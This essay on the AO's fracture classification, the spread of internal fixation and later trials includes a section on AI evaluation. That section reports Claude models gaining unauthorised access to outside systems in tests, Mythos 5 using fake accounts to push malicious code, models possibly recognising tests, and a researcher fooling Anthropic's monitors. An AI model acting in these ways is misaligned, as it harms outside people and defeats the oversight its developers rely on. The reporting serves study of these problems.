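Surgeons can compare records only if they use the same words for the same injury, and one surgeon might call a break bad that another considers routine. The AO therefore created a classification that gives each fracture a code. In the code 42-A3, the 4 stands for the shin, the 2 for the middle section of the bone, the A for a simple break into two main pieces, and the 3 for a break that runs straight across. Fractures in each section of a bone are divided into three types, each type into three groups, and each group into three subgroups, which makes 27 subgroups per section.

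Müller and three colleagues, including Schatzker, published the system as an English book in 1990, after an earlier version in French. The Documentation Center had been collecting cases for about thirty years before surgeons could use this book to describe them.

To test such a system, researchers give several surgeons the same X-rays and count how often they choose the same code. The raw count overstates the system's reliability, because surgeons will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two surgeons each put 60 of 100 fractures in type A, 30 in B and 10 in C, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on about 46 (36 in A, 9 in B and 1 in C). They agreed on 34 more than that, out of a possible 54, which gives a kappa of 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than luck.

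Surgeons agree more often on the type than on the subgroup. This is partly unavoidable, because two people can agree on the subgroup only if they also agree on the type and the group. A researcher who compares results subgroup by subgroup may therefore be comparing different injuries, even though a code with 27 possibilities looks more precise than one with three.

Surgery can also bias how fractures are classified. A surgeon who opens the leg may see cracks that the X-ray missed and give the fracture a more serious code. A doctor who treats the same injury in plaster sees only the X-ray and gives it a milder code. Within each class, operated patients then have milder injuries on average than patients treated in plaster, which makes surgery look better than it is. Researchers can prevent this by having the same people code every fracture from X-rays taken before treatment.

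### What AI evaluators write down

AI evaluators can keep more complete records than the AO's surgeons could, because software can save the full transcript of every test and nobody has to remember to fill in a coloured sheet. Someone still has to find the important cases among those transcripts.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had instructions saying that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company searched for more:

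| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First search, by AI agents | About 141,000 | Three incidents |
| Transcripts the first search had missed | Not stated | A fourth incident, from January 2026 |
| Wider search | About 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | The same four, and nothing else as serious |

Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, so an outsider's request helped expose a gap in the company's own search. The wider search is reassuring, but Claude was looking for misbehaviour by Claude and might overlook kinds it does not recognise as wrong.

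Other researchers also need to see the evidence. AO members could look at each other's cases, but AI companies compete and have more to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

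METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). For now, much of that information comes from the companies whose models misbehaved.

### Whether test scores predict behaviour after release

A test is most useful if it predicts what a model will do once customers are using it. To check this, evaluators would write down a prediction before release, such as how often an agent will exceed its instructions, and then count how often it does. The AO did something similar for plates with its check-ups at four and twelve months.

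An agent that completes 1,000 test tasks without wrongly deleting a file could still plausibly do so in as many as 3 of every 1,000 tasks. If customers then gave it 10 million tasks a week, it might wrongly delete files in up to 30,000 of them. Even that limit assumes that the test tasks resemble the customers' tasks and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

Few published studies make this comparison properly, but some cases come close. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. METR found misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and based its opinion partly on the model's record since public release. In August, Anthropic found the January incident, which involved an early version of the same model. The incident occurred during a test, not in a customer's hands, but it went unnoticed for two months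 before METR's review and for months afterwards, which shows that a clean record depends partly on how hard people have looked.

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. METR had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

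In August the British institute AISI reported on its own tests of Mythos 5. It had asked the model to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network and had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its usual practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

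METR had measured what the model could do, so its test was unlikely to predict this. Better scores are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have had better training, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, their good behaviour in it would be little evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

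Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in detail from this kind of evidence. Part of it concerns misalignment, where a model has aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at acting secretly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases. It based this partly on its experience with earlier models, much as the AO argued from its past patients. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in its case, including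 that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

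Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

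There was already some reason to worry about the monitoring. In a progress report for June 2026, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

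The reviewers' most important doubt was whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that the method correctly reports low risk for 95 percent of safe models. If it reports low risk for 80 percent of dangerous models too, a low-risk result reduces the chance of danger only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. If it reports low risk for only 10 percent of dangerous models, the same result reduces the chance to about 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the reviewers could agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still put little trust in its methods.

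An argument that depends on models' limited ability also gets weaker as they improve. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's private data, METR reviewed a different part of the same report, about AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

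## Did the courses and the standard set cause the spread?

AI evaluators have a reason to copy the AO's courses and instrument set only if these helped to spread internal fixation. The AO grew in the same decades that internal fixation spread. This could be because the AO persuaded surgeons to operate, or because surgeons were turning to fracture surgery anyway and went to the AO to learn how.

### Counting the courses

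Joeris and colleagues count 66 people at the first Davos course, three fewer than the AO's own timeline, and 530 in 1969. Almost 90 percent of those who came to Davos were from abroad. From 1965 the AO also taught in other countries. The first four rows below come from Joeris and colleagues, and the last two from a timeline by the AO Foundation:

| Year | First AO course in |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Germany |
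| 1968 | Yugoslavia |
| 1969 | Canada |
| 1970 | Austria and the United States |
| 1975 | Brazil |
| 1977 | Egypt, with 26 surgeons |

By 1994 the AO had taught in 62 countries besides Switzerland. By 2016 it had held about 8,700 courses outside Davos with 580,000 participants, and another 65,000 had attended courses in Davos. A surgeon who took three courses was probably counted three times. The totals also include webinars from 2008 onwards and estimates for years with missing records.

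Most of this growth came too late to explain why surgeons gave up plaster. Winker, in *Die Arbeitsgruppe „Aus- und Fortbildung“ der deutschen Sektion der AO-International*, says the AO had trained more than 120,000 doctors by the end of 1999. If the two counts are comparable, about four in five attendances came after 1999, when internal fixation was already routine. In some countries surgeons now have to take an AO course to qualify in orthopaedics, so the success of internal fixation there increases course attendance.

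The courses of the 1960s matter more for the causal question. If attendance at Davos rose steadily from 66 to 530, about 3,000 people went there in the first ten years. That is few for a worldwide change, but some of them had a lot of influence. *Uppsala University Hospital 300 years* (Johansson, 2009) reports that Sven Olerud, a professor at Uppsala, brought the AO's technique to Sweden. Trainees usually change how they operate when their professor does.

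It is also unclear when surgeons switched to internal fixation. The American College of Surgeons' *No scalpel required* (2021) dates its worldwide dominance to the late 1960s, before the AO had taught any courses in the United States. But Hansjörg Wyss, who joined the leadership of the manufacturer Synthes USA in 1977, says in the AO Foundation's *Reflections on the AO* (2023) that American surgeons were ten years behind Europeans. The College's date is a passing remark in an article about plaster and splints, and Wyss made a fortune selling implants, so neither claim is a careful measurement.

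They may also refer to different things. Surgeons were pinning hip fractures before the AO existed, and some Americans had designed their own nails. One American surgeon who trained in the late 1960s recalled that plaster was standard for most broken ankles in 1967, and that by the early 1970s surgeons operated on most of the complex ones. Internal fixation of some kind could therefore have been common in the United States while the AO's version was still rare.

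### Why earlier surgeons did not succeed

Lambotte, Danis and Küntscher all had techniques that worked when they used them, but Joeris and colleagues note that none of these techniques spread as the AO's did. *Frequency and Reasons for Fixation Hardware Removal After Orthognathic Surgery*, a study of jaw operations, mentions in its history of the field that Lambotte had a set of instruments. So a set was not enough, though Lambotte did most of his work before antibiotics, when many surgeons would have refused to open a closed fracture however good the tools were.

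Küntscher is a fairer comparison, and his nail is the best historical evidence that training mattered. Schell and colleagues credit it with making doctors seriously question traction and bed rest in the 1940s. The nail still fell out of use in the United States after antibiotics had arrived, and Schatzker blames the lack of teaching. The nail was sound, since the AO later put its own version in the set.

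Danis is an intermediate case. Müller learned Danis's method in a one-day visit, but few other surgeons adopted it. Danis ran no courses and had no group of hospital chiefs who had agreed to operate the same way.

Three cases can't settle the matter, especially as the three men differed from the AO in many other ways. Plaster, the losing treatment, was also well organised. Schlich describes Böhler's standard method, trained staff and careful records, which may have helped plaster to hold out. The AO did not teach a course in Austria until 1970, five years after Germany and two years after Yugoslavia, although Austria borders Switzerland and shares a language with most of it. Böhler's influence is a likely reason.

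Not everything the AO produced caught on, either. *History of surgical approaches in orthopaedics* describes a thin 1984 AO textbook on how to cut down to the bone. It had instructive drawings but covered only some of the routes, and it never became very popular. A fuller book by two outsiders, Stanley Hoppenfeld and Piet de Boer, came out the same year and reached its sixth edition in 2021. Surgeons chose this more useful book even though the AO had courses in dozens of countries by then.

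### Switzerland, East Germany and the United States

The AO had much more control over who used its methods in some countries than in others, so comparing countries is more informative than a rising total. Schlich's *Degrees of control* (2002) compares Switzerland, East Germany and the United States from the 1950s to the 1990s.

In Switzerland the AO itself had control, through its founders' hospitals, its Technical Commission and its limits on who could buy the set. The method took hold there first, despite the attack on it in Bern in 1960. But Müller operated in Switzerland, and the founders knew most of the other chiefs there, so friendship may explain the early start as much as the rules do.

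In East Germany the state ran the hospitals and controlled imports, so it could decide which surgeons got Western implants. In *Surgery, Science and Industry*, Schlich calls this "optimized control" and treats the country as a success for the AO. By 1970 the state film studio had made a short film, *Platten Osteosynthese (Ao) bei kurzem Oberschenkeldrehbruch*, about using the AO's method to plate a spiral fracture of the thigh.

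Schlich's chapter on the United States is called "The Long Road to Success". Jeannet's *Cracking the US Market* (2019) explains that the AO's agreement with its manufacturers gave Straumann the United States and Canada to itself. This exclusivity was worth little until enough surgeons wanted to operate the AO's way, and progress was much slower than in Europe.

The AO's founders also put their own money into a bankrupt American company, which became Synthes USA. According to Wyss, the company could not make implants, had to buy them from the Swiss producers, and paid more for them than its competitors did.

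Wyss says that bringing American surgeons to Switzerland for a year finally worked. By his account, they went home and began operating "clandestinely", at weekends and at night, with great results. Wyss found some of them and had them teach alongside surgeons from other countries, starting with a huge course in Sun Valley in 1979. The AO didn't set up its North American organisation until 1992, and Wyss says everybody at the AO except Allgöwer opposed it.

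In the United States, a first course in 1970 and a standard set for sale did not change practice quickly. Hospitals also needed respected local surgeons who had learned the method properly and could show it to colleagues. Wyss has an interest in this account, but it fits what happened to Küntscher's nail.

East Germany helps to rule out the explanation that surgeons operated because somebody was making money from it. Light (1985), in *Values and Structure in the German Health Care Systems*, calls the division of Germany about as close to a natural experiment as history offers, because two very different health systems grew from the same origins. The AO's method succeeded both in West Germany, which had private manufacturers and the first AO course abroad, and in East Germany, which had state medicine. Profit may have sped up adoption in the West, but surgeons in the East evidently adopted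 the method without it.

### Other things that changed after the war

**Antibiotics** are the most serious rival explanation, but they explain only why surgeons could operate after 1945, not why they adopted the AO's method in particular. They made it much safer to open a closed fracture, and without them the AO would probably have had little more success than Lambotte. But they were available in every rich country, including the United States, where the AO's method spread slowly. Schatzker adds that they helped patients survive without improving how well the limb worked afterwards.

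**Better steel** came partly from the AO's work. According to *History of AO VET*, some early AO plates and screws corroded or broke, and in 1960 Willenegger asked Straumann for help. Ortrun Pohler examined the failed implants and traced the corrosion to impurities and a poor mixture of metals.

The breakages had a different cause. If the surgeon left a gap in the bone or fixed it loosely, the plate bent slightly every time the patient put weight on the leg, and a small crack grew until the metal snapped. Straumann's improved steel became the model for the international standard, so other companies benefited from it too. But even a good plate could break if the surgeon left a gap, and the remedy for that was training.

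Some tools had nothing to do with the AO. *A historical review of calcaneal fractures* attributes the turning point in treating broken heels to antibiotics, suitable implants, better repair of the surrounding flesh, and CT scans, which show the broken joint in far more detail than an ordinary X-ray. CT was not available in 1965, so even a surgeon who had taken every AO course could not have seen the damage to a shattered heel clearly.

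**Road accidents** rose as more people bought cars, and the injured filled hospital beds. Traction for a broken thigh took three months, so a ward with twenty beds could treat about eighty a year. If accidents doubled, the hospital needed either twenty more beds or a faster treatment. *A Concert between Biology and Biomechanics* lists the cost of long hospital stays and patients' expectations among the reasons for the move to surgery.

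Hospitals felt this pressure both in countries that changed early and in countries that changed late. More accidents also mean more patients in plaster unless surgeons already know how to operate.

**Insurers** paid heavily when patients did not recover and wanted them back at work, but they had wanted this for decades before 1958, and Böhler had used their figures to argue for better plaster. Wyss says American insurers used to pay for implants automatically. That must have made it easier for surgeons to keep operating once they had learned how, but it did not make them learn early.

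**The founders' jobs** mattered a great deal at first, because several founders could decide how their own hospitals treated fractures. The AO had no such power in Uppsala or Toronto, where it had to win over chiefs who were not founders. It did this through courses, visits and fellowships. It began a formal fellowship programme in 1971, had trained 86 fellows by 1974, and from 1990 took about 200 a year.

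Specialisation may also have contributed to the spread, because a surgeon who treats broken legs every week has more reason to learn a difficult operation than a general surgeon who also does many other kinds of surgery. In the early 1950s general surgeons treated most fractures in Europe and North America, while orthopaedic surgeons dealt mainly with conditions such as polio, deformities and arthritis. At Uppsala, orthopaedic surgeons took over fracture treatment around 1970.

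### How much credit the AO deserves

Joeris and colleagues, two of whom worked for the AO, concede that another organisation might have formed and done the same job, and that nobody can tell how long internal fixation would have taken to spread without the AO. This is a large concession, because their estimate of the money and lives saved uses the effect of internal fixation as a proxy for the AO's effect. *Impact of osteosynthesis in fracture care*, which sets out the cost model, compares the real world with one in which the technique did not exist. It also dates the technique's invention to 1958, more than half a century after Lambotte named it.

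An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A country has 10,000 operable fractures a year. With the AO, the share that surgeons operate on rises steadily from 10 percent in 1960 to 70 percent in 1980 and then stays there. Without the AO, the same rise happens ten years later.

- By 2020, surgeons in the country with the AO have done 360,000 operations.
- In the country without it, they have done 300,000.
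- The AO caused 60,000 operations, or one in six.

The AO's share of the 360,000 depends on how much later internal fixation would have spread without it. If the delay had been twenty years, the share would be one in three, whereas a comparison with a world that had no internal fixation would credit the AO with all 360,000. The history gives only rough clues about the length of the delay. Lambotte's work went half a century without becoming routine, which suggests a long one. But for most of that time there were no antibiotics, and after 1945 the pressure on hospital beds was pushing everyone towards surgery.

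The AO probably brought the spread of fracture surgery forward by years, and perhaps by a decade or two in Switzerland and the countries where it taught first. It probably made less difference to the timing in the United States, where some operations were already common and the AO was slow to organise. It also gave surgeons in many countries the same plates and the same steps, which they might not have had if each manufacturer had promoted its own. The courses and fellowships seem to have mattered more than the standard set, since Lambotte had a set and other companies soon sold screws of the AO type. Wyss says several competitors also tried to set up courses and failed.

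A better test would be whether the share of fractures each hospital operated on rose soon after it first sent a surgeon to Davos, compared with similar hospitals that had not yet sent anyone. Even this test would have a weakness, because the hospitals that went first were probably the most eager to operate.

None of this evidence shows that patients were better off. The number of surgeons trained or plates sold measures how well the AO spread its method, but good teaching can spread a harmful operation just as efficiently, as the training sessions for Norian's bone cement did. Surgeons who left Davos convinced of the method could have been right to use it on a broken thigh but wrong to use it on a broken ankle, so researchers had to test it in separate trials for each kind of fracture.

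## What randomised trials later found, and how the AO changed its advice

Randomised trials comparing AO surgery with plaster began about twenty years after the AO was founded, and most of the large ones appeared after 2010. Together with older evidence, they suggest that the AO was right to operate on broken thighs and shins, but too confident about operating on several types of fracture near joints, especially in older people. By the time most of the large trials appeared, the AO had already changed its advice on how to operate, mostly because of what its members had seen in the laboratory and the operating room.

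### The first comparisons

The earliest comparisons were of shin fractures. In a Rotterdam thesis, *De oefenstabiele onderbeensosteosynthese*, Bender (1970) studied the AO's compression plate in broken lower legs. The subtitle describes the study as comparative but does not mention random assignment.

*Tibial Shaft Fractures* (Jensen, Hansen and Johansen, 1977), a Danish study, compared 102 shins treated conservatively with 64 that had AO compression plates and 41 that had older plates. Of the shins treated conservatively, 21 percent healed out of line, a higher share than after plating. But the surgeons chose each patient's treatment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

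In 1979, van der Linden and Larsson published what was probably the first randomised trial, which compared plates with conservative treatment for broken shins. Kristensen (1979) reported bone infections, slow healing and bones that broke again among 92 shins that surgeons at one Danish hospital had treated with compression plates. Some Scandinavian surgeons were already going back to plaster for many shins.

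In later prospective studies, which follow patients forward from their treatment, about 32 percent of shins treated without surgery healed crooked. The figure was 3 percent when the surgeon widened the hollow of the bone before inserting a nail, and zero with a plate. But 9 percent of plated shins had a superficial infection, three times the rate with that kind of nail.

The nail was therefore the better compromise for most broken shins. In one randomised trial, patients with a nail healed faster, had fewer crooked or shortened legs and went back to work sooner than patients treated without surgery. But surgeons were still comparing the two treatments decades after the AO began teaching its operations. Karladani, Granhed and colleagues (2000), in *Displaced tibial shaft fractures*, randomly assigned 27 patients to a nail and 26 to a cast.

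Small trials like this were typical. *Fixation versus primary replacement of displaced femoral neck fractures in the elderly* notes that only 3.4 percent of the articles in a leading American bone surgery journal in 2003 and 2004 were randomised trials, and that such trials averaged 113 patients.

### Surgery against a cast, sling or brace

In an unstable ankle fracture, the foot can slip out from under the shin. Surgeons usually fix the fracture with a plate and screws. *Close Contact Casting vs Surgery for Initial Treatment of Unstable Ankle Fractures* (Willett, Keene and colleagues, 2016) compared this operation with a cast in 620 people over 60 at 24 British hospitals.

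In the cast group, a surgeon lined up the bones while the patient was under anaesthetic, then moulded plaster closely around the lower leg with very little padding. Patients could still have surgery if the bones slipped in the following weeks. After six months, staff who did not know which treatment each patient had received measured the ankle through a bandage that hid any scar.

The ankles worked equally well in both groups. Of the patients who had surgery, 10 percent had an infection or a wound that broke open and 6 percent needed a further operation, compared with 1 percent for each among patients with casts. But 15 percent of the ankles in casts healed out of line, compared with 3 percent after surgery, and 52 of the 275 patients who started in a cast (19 percent) later had surgery because the bones had slipped. The results support trying a cast first, provided that a surgeon is available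 if it fails.

*Management of Geriatric Ankle Fractures* reports that three years later, patients whose ankles had healed out of line had slightly worse function, but the difference was too small to matter to them. Younger adults may not need surgery either. According to *Exploring trends in admissions and treatment for ankle fractures*, two trials of fractures on the outer side of the ankle found that patients had the same function after a year whether or not they had surgery.

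*Surgical fixation with K-wires versus casting in adults* (Costa, Achten and colleagues, 2022) studied 500 people whose broken wrist needed straightening. The surgeon straightened the wrist, then either moulded a cast around it or pushed thin metal wires through the skin into the bone and added an ordinary cast. In the group without wires, 33 people (13 percent) needed surgery within six weeks because the bone had slipped. Their wrists seem to have recovered as well as everyone else's, although they are too few to be sure.

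**Shoulders.** *Surgical vs nonsurgical treatment of adults with displaced fractures* (2015) reports on PROFHER, a trial of 250 people with a break at the top of the upper arm. They had either a sling or surgery, usually with a locking plate, whose screws thread into both the plate and the bone and so stay at a fixed angle. NIHR, the British public body that paid for the trial, titled its summary *surgery is no more effective than a sling for misaligned shoulder fractures* and put the average extra cost of surgery at £1,781 per patient after two years.

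| Fracture | Patients | Score | Surgery | No surgery | Smallest difference the researchers thought mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle, over 60 | 620 | Function at 6 months, 0 to 100, higher is better | 66.0 | 64.5 | 6 |
| Wrist | 500 | Pain and disability at 12 months, 0 to 100, lower is better | 20.7 | 21.2 | 6 |
| Shoulder | 250 | Function over 2 years, 0 to 48, higher is better | 39.1 | 38.3 | 5 |

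These trials were large enough to rule out a useful average benefit on these scores. In the wrist trial, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4.3 points in favour of the wires to 3.7 points against them, so even the largest plausible benefit from surgery was below 6 points.

Critics of PROFHER point out that an average can still hide patients who would have done better with surgery. *Let's Agree to Disagree on Operative versus Nonoperative (LADON) treatment* notes that only 250 of the 563 eligible people agreed to take part, and that 66 surgeons treated the 109 patients who had surgery. People whose surgeon was sure they needed an operation may have been less likely to join.

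But other studies agree with PROFHER. *Imaging-based assessment of fracture stability does not reliably predict outcomes* reports that PROFHER's patients still showed no difference between treatments after five years, and that a Nordic trial of 88 people aged 60 or older found none after two. Surgeons have also tried replacing the shoulder joint instead of fixing the fracture. *Reverse Shoulder Arthroplasty Versus Non-operative Treatment*, which pooled trials of joint replacement for worse fractures in older people, reports that the benefit to function is uncertain and that only patients with a new joint needed repeat operations.

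**The shaft of the upper arm.** The case for surgery is stronger here. *Treatment of adult patients with a humeral shaft fracture* compares three trials of surgery against a brace. Patients recovered faster after surgery, but those in braces had caught up within a year. The bone more often failed to heal in a brace:

| Trial | Failed to heal in a brace | Failed to heal after surgery |
|---|---|---|
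| Brazil | 15% | 0% |
| Finland | 25% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 18% | 6% |

In the Finnish trial, 30 percent of the patients in braces eventually had surgery. Two years after the injury, their average disability score was 17.5 out of 100, against 6.8 for patients who had surgery at the start and 6.0 for those whose brace had worked. The average for everyone who started in a brace was about 9.5, which looks close to 6.8 even though three in ten of them did much worse. By five years the groups were alike. Surgery carried more risk of infection and nerve damage, which a patient has to weigh against a sizeable chance of a slow recovery with a brace.

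*Treatment of displaced intra-articular calcaneus fractures* reviews trials of heel fractures that extend into the joint below the ankle. In 2002, Buckley and colleagues found similar results with and without surgery. Women, people under 29 and people not claiming workers' compensation did better with surgery, and so did patients whose surgeon had fitted the joint together almost exactly. That last finding is hard to use when deciding whether to operate, because nobody knows how good the fit will be until afterwards.

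In the UK heel trial, which Griffin and colleagues published in 2014, 151 patients were doing about equally well after two years with or without surgery, and those who had surgery had more complications. Some other trials favoured surgery for selected patients, and the review draws no firm conclusion.

### Fractures where surgery won

Counting these trials would give an unfair picture of fracture surgery, because researchers mostly run trials where surgeons disagree, and usually don't run them where the benefit looks obvious.

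Thigh fractures are the clearest example. The alternative to a nail is three or four months in traction, and it would be hard to persuade a patient in a rich country to risk that for a trial. According to *Impact of osteosynthesis in fracture care*, surgeons in rich countries now operate on nearly all broken thighs and shins.

Hip fractures in old people are similar. *Similar mortality rates in hip fracture patients over the past 31 years* reviews 70 randomised trials from 1981 to 2012 with 13,379 patients. Thirty-eight compared ways of fixing the hip, 14 compared fixing with replacing, and 14 compared kinds of replacement, so hardly any tested whether to operate at all.

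Some wrists also do better with surgery. *Surgical versus non-surgical treatment of intra-articular comminuted distal radius fractures*, published in 2026, used data on 13,356 fractures from a Swedish register. The share of wrists that a hospital operated on in a year ranged from 7 to 66 percent. If hospitals see similar injuries, a patient's chance of surgery depends partly on where they live, which resembles random assignment. Patients with a shattered joint surface had better function a year later with surgery, by 11.9 points for one class of fracture and about 19 for the worst.

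This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because a hospital that operates often may also differ in other ways, such as its physiotherapy. But it includes patients whom the wrist trial excluded because surgeons could not line up their joint surface without opening the wrist.

Some elbow fractures in children may be another case. *Surgical versus conservative management* (2026) pooled studies of small breaks on the outer side of the elbow. The bone later slipped out of place in 18.4 percent of children treated without surgery and 5.4 percent of those who had it, so surgeons would have to operate on about eight children to prevent one slip.

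More trial results are expected. *Surgical versus non‑surgical treatment of proximal humerus fracture* describes a trial of shoulder surgery in people aged 50 to 65, who are younger than most of PROFHER's patients. Another trial, *The Scandinavian Displaced Lateral Clavicle trial (ScanDiLaC)*, tests surgery for breaks near the outer end of the collarbone.

### One implant against another

Many trials compare two operations. They help a surgeon who has already decided to operate, but they provide no evidence that the patient needed surgery.

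*Percutaneous fixation with Kirschner wires versus volar locking plate fixation in adults* (Costa, Achten and colleagues, 2014) reported on 461 people whose surgeons had decided that their broken wrist needed surgery. Half had wires and half had a locking plate. After a year, the plate group did better by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, far less than the 6 points that would matter. The wires were cheaper and took about half an hour less to put in.

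Smaller, single-hospital trials had suggested that plates were better for broken wrists, and surgeons had already put them into millions of patients. *Distal Radius Fractures* reports that plating has been the most common operation for these fractures since the early 2000s. The newer implant had spread before there was good evidence for it, much as the AO's first plates had, although by then surgeons knew how to run trials.

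FixDT, another British trial, dealt with fractures of the shin just above the ankle, where a plate can cause wound problems because there is little flesh over the bone. As Achten, Parsons and colleagues (2015) explain in *UK Fixation of Distal Tibia Fractures (UK FixDT)*, the trial tested whether a nail or a locking plate left patients less disabled after six months. *Intramedullary Nailing Versus Plate Fixation* reports that, among 321 patients, disability was similar at six months, but those with nails recovered faster at first, and the nail was probably better value for money. *Comparison Between Nailing and Plating in the Treatment of Distal Tibial Fractures* found ten trials of the same choice, with only 782 patients in total.

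Researchers are also still testing what patients should do after surgery. The AO always wanted patients to move their joints early, but surgeons often told them to keep weight off the leg for weeks. *Immediate weight-bearing after tibial plateau fractures internal fixation* (2025) reports an Egyptian trial of 106 people with a plated fracture at the top of the shin. Those who put weight on the leg immediately had better results than those who waited, and the two groups' X-rays looked similar.

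### Why the AO stopped asking for an exact fit everywhere

In the 1960s the AO wanted surgeons to put every piece of bone back exactly and hold it completely still. This worked well for clean breaks, but when a shaft had broken into many pieces, the surgeon had to make a long cut and strip muscle from the bone to reach them. Stripping the muscle also removed the blood vessels that fed the bone, and some pieces died. Dead bone does not heal and is easily infected. The plate then carried the load for months and sometimes broke.

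Bone under a plate often became porous, and some healed bones broke again after surgeons removed the plate. Surgeons at first thought the bone had weakened from lack of use because the plate carried so much of the load. Stephan Perren and colleagues at the AO's laboratory in Davos found evidence that the plate instead caused the damage by pressing on the bone's surface and cutting off its blood supply.

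The AO's designers responded by reducing the contact between plate and bone. First they cut grooves into the underside of the plate. PC-Fix, the plate-like device that AO researchers studied in the 1990s, came next and touched the bone only at small points. An ordinary plate has to press against the bone because friction holds it in place. Screws that lock into the plate can carry the load themselves, so the plate can sit slightly above the bone.

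Surgeons were learning something similar from patients, whose shattered bones often healed well with a nail inside them even though nobody had fitted the pieces together. In the 1980s surgeons such as Jeffrey Mast and Reinhold Ganz began pulling on the two ends of a broken bone until the attached flesh drew the fragments roughly into line. They then fixed a long plate to the two ends and left the middle alone. Later surgeons slid the plate under the muscle through small cuts.

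Perren's work on strain helps to explain why this succeeds. Strain is the movement at a gap divided by the width of the gap. Suppose the two ends of a bone move by half a millimetre when the patient takes a step:

- With one clean break and a gap of 1 mm, the strain is 0.5 / 1, or 50 percent.
- With a shattered section that has five gaps of 2 mm, each gap takes a fifth of the movement, so the strain is 0.1 / 2, or 5 percent.

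Solid bone tears at a strain of about 2 percent, but the cartilage in a callus can survive about 10 percent. At 5 percent, a callus can form and stiffen the fracture, reducing the movement until bone can replace the callus, but at 50 percent a callus cannot form. A clean break therefore needs compression to stop the movement, while a shattered shaft can heal with a little movement if its blood supply is intact.

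The AO now advises surgeons to choose the method to suit the fracture:

| Fracture | Position of the pieces | Fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Through a joint surface | Exact | Completely still |
| Clean break in a shaft | Close fit | Compression plate, or a nail that allows slight movement |
| Shattered shaft | Correct length, line and rotation only | Nail or bridging plate that allows slight movement |

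The AO's four principles kept almost the same headings, but the first two changed meaning. Restoring the anatomy of a shaft no longer requires a perfect fit, and stable fixation no longer has to stop all movement. The AO took about thirty years of failures and animal experiments to decide that, in a shaft, preserving the blood supply should usually take priority over an exact fit.

Randomised trials played little part in this change, which was about how to operate. The later trials of casts and slings tested whether to operate, and the ankle trial also raises doubts about advice the AO still gives. The AO considers an exact fit most important in joints, but in that trial older people whose ankles healed out of line did almost as well as the rest. Younger people may lose more from a poor fit, because their joints have to last for decades.

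The AO has given clinical studies more money. According to Joeris and colleagues, it spent about twice as much on laboratory and animal research as on clinical research in 2013, but nearly equal amounts by 2019, out of a total of about 25 million francs a year. Its research foundation also paid for the pilot of the British ankle trial, whose result went against routine surgery.

### The estimate of 925 billion francs

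To argue that it succeeded, the AO relies on a much larger figure than any trial has produced. Joeris and colleagues say that internal fixation saved "at least 925 billion" Swiss francs in 17 rich countries between 1958 and 2017. *Impact of osteosynthesis in fracture care* explains the calculation. One of the researchers was the AO's immediate past president.

They used a decision tree, a diagram in which each patient follows one of several branches:

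1. The patient has surgery or conservative treatment.
2. The fracture heals normally or has a complication, such as an infection after surgery or a bone that fails to heal in plaster.
3. The patient does or does not get a blood clot.

Each branch has a probability, a medical cost, a number of months off work and a risk of death. Averaging the branches gives an expected cost for each treatment. The researchers multiplied the difference between the treatments' expected costs by the number of fractures in Switzerland, then scaled the result to the other countries, adjusting for population, wages and how late each country took up the surgery.

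| Fracture | Saving in 17 countries, billion francs |
|---|---|
| Thigh and hip, under 65 | 272 |
| Shin, under 65 | 507 |
| Radius (forearm bone on the thumb side), under 65 | 77 |
| Hip, 70 and over | 69 |
| Total | 925 |

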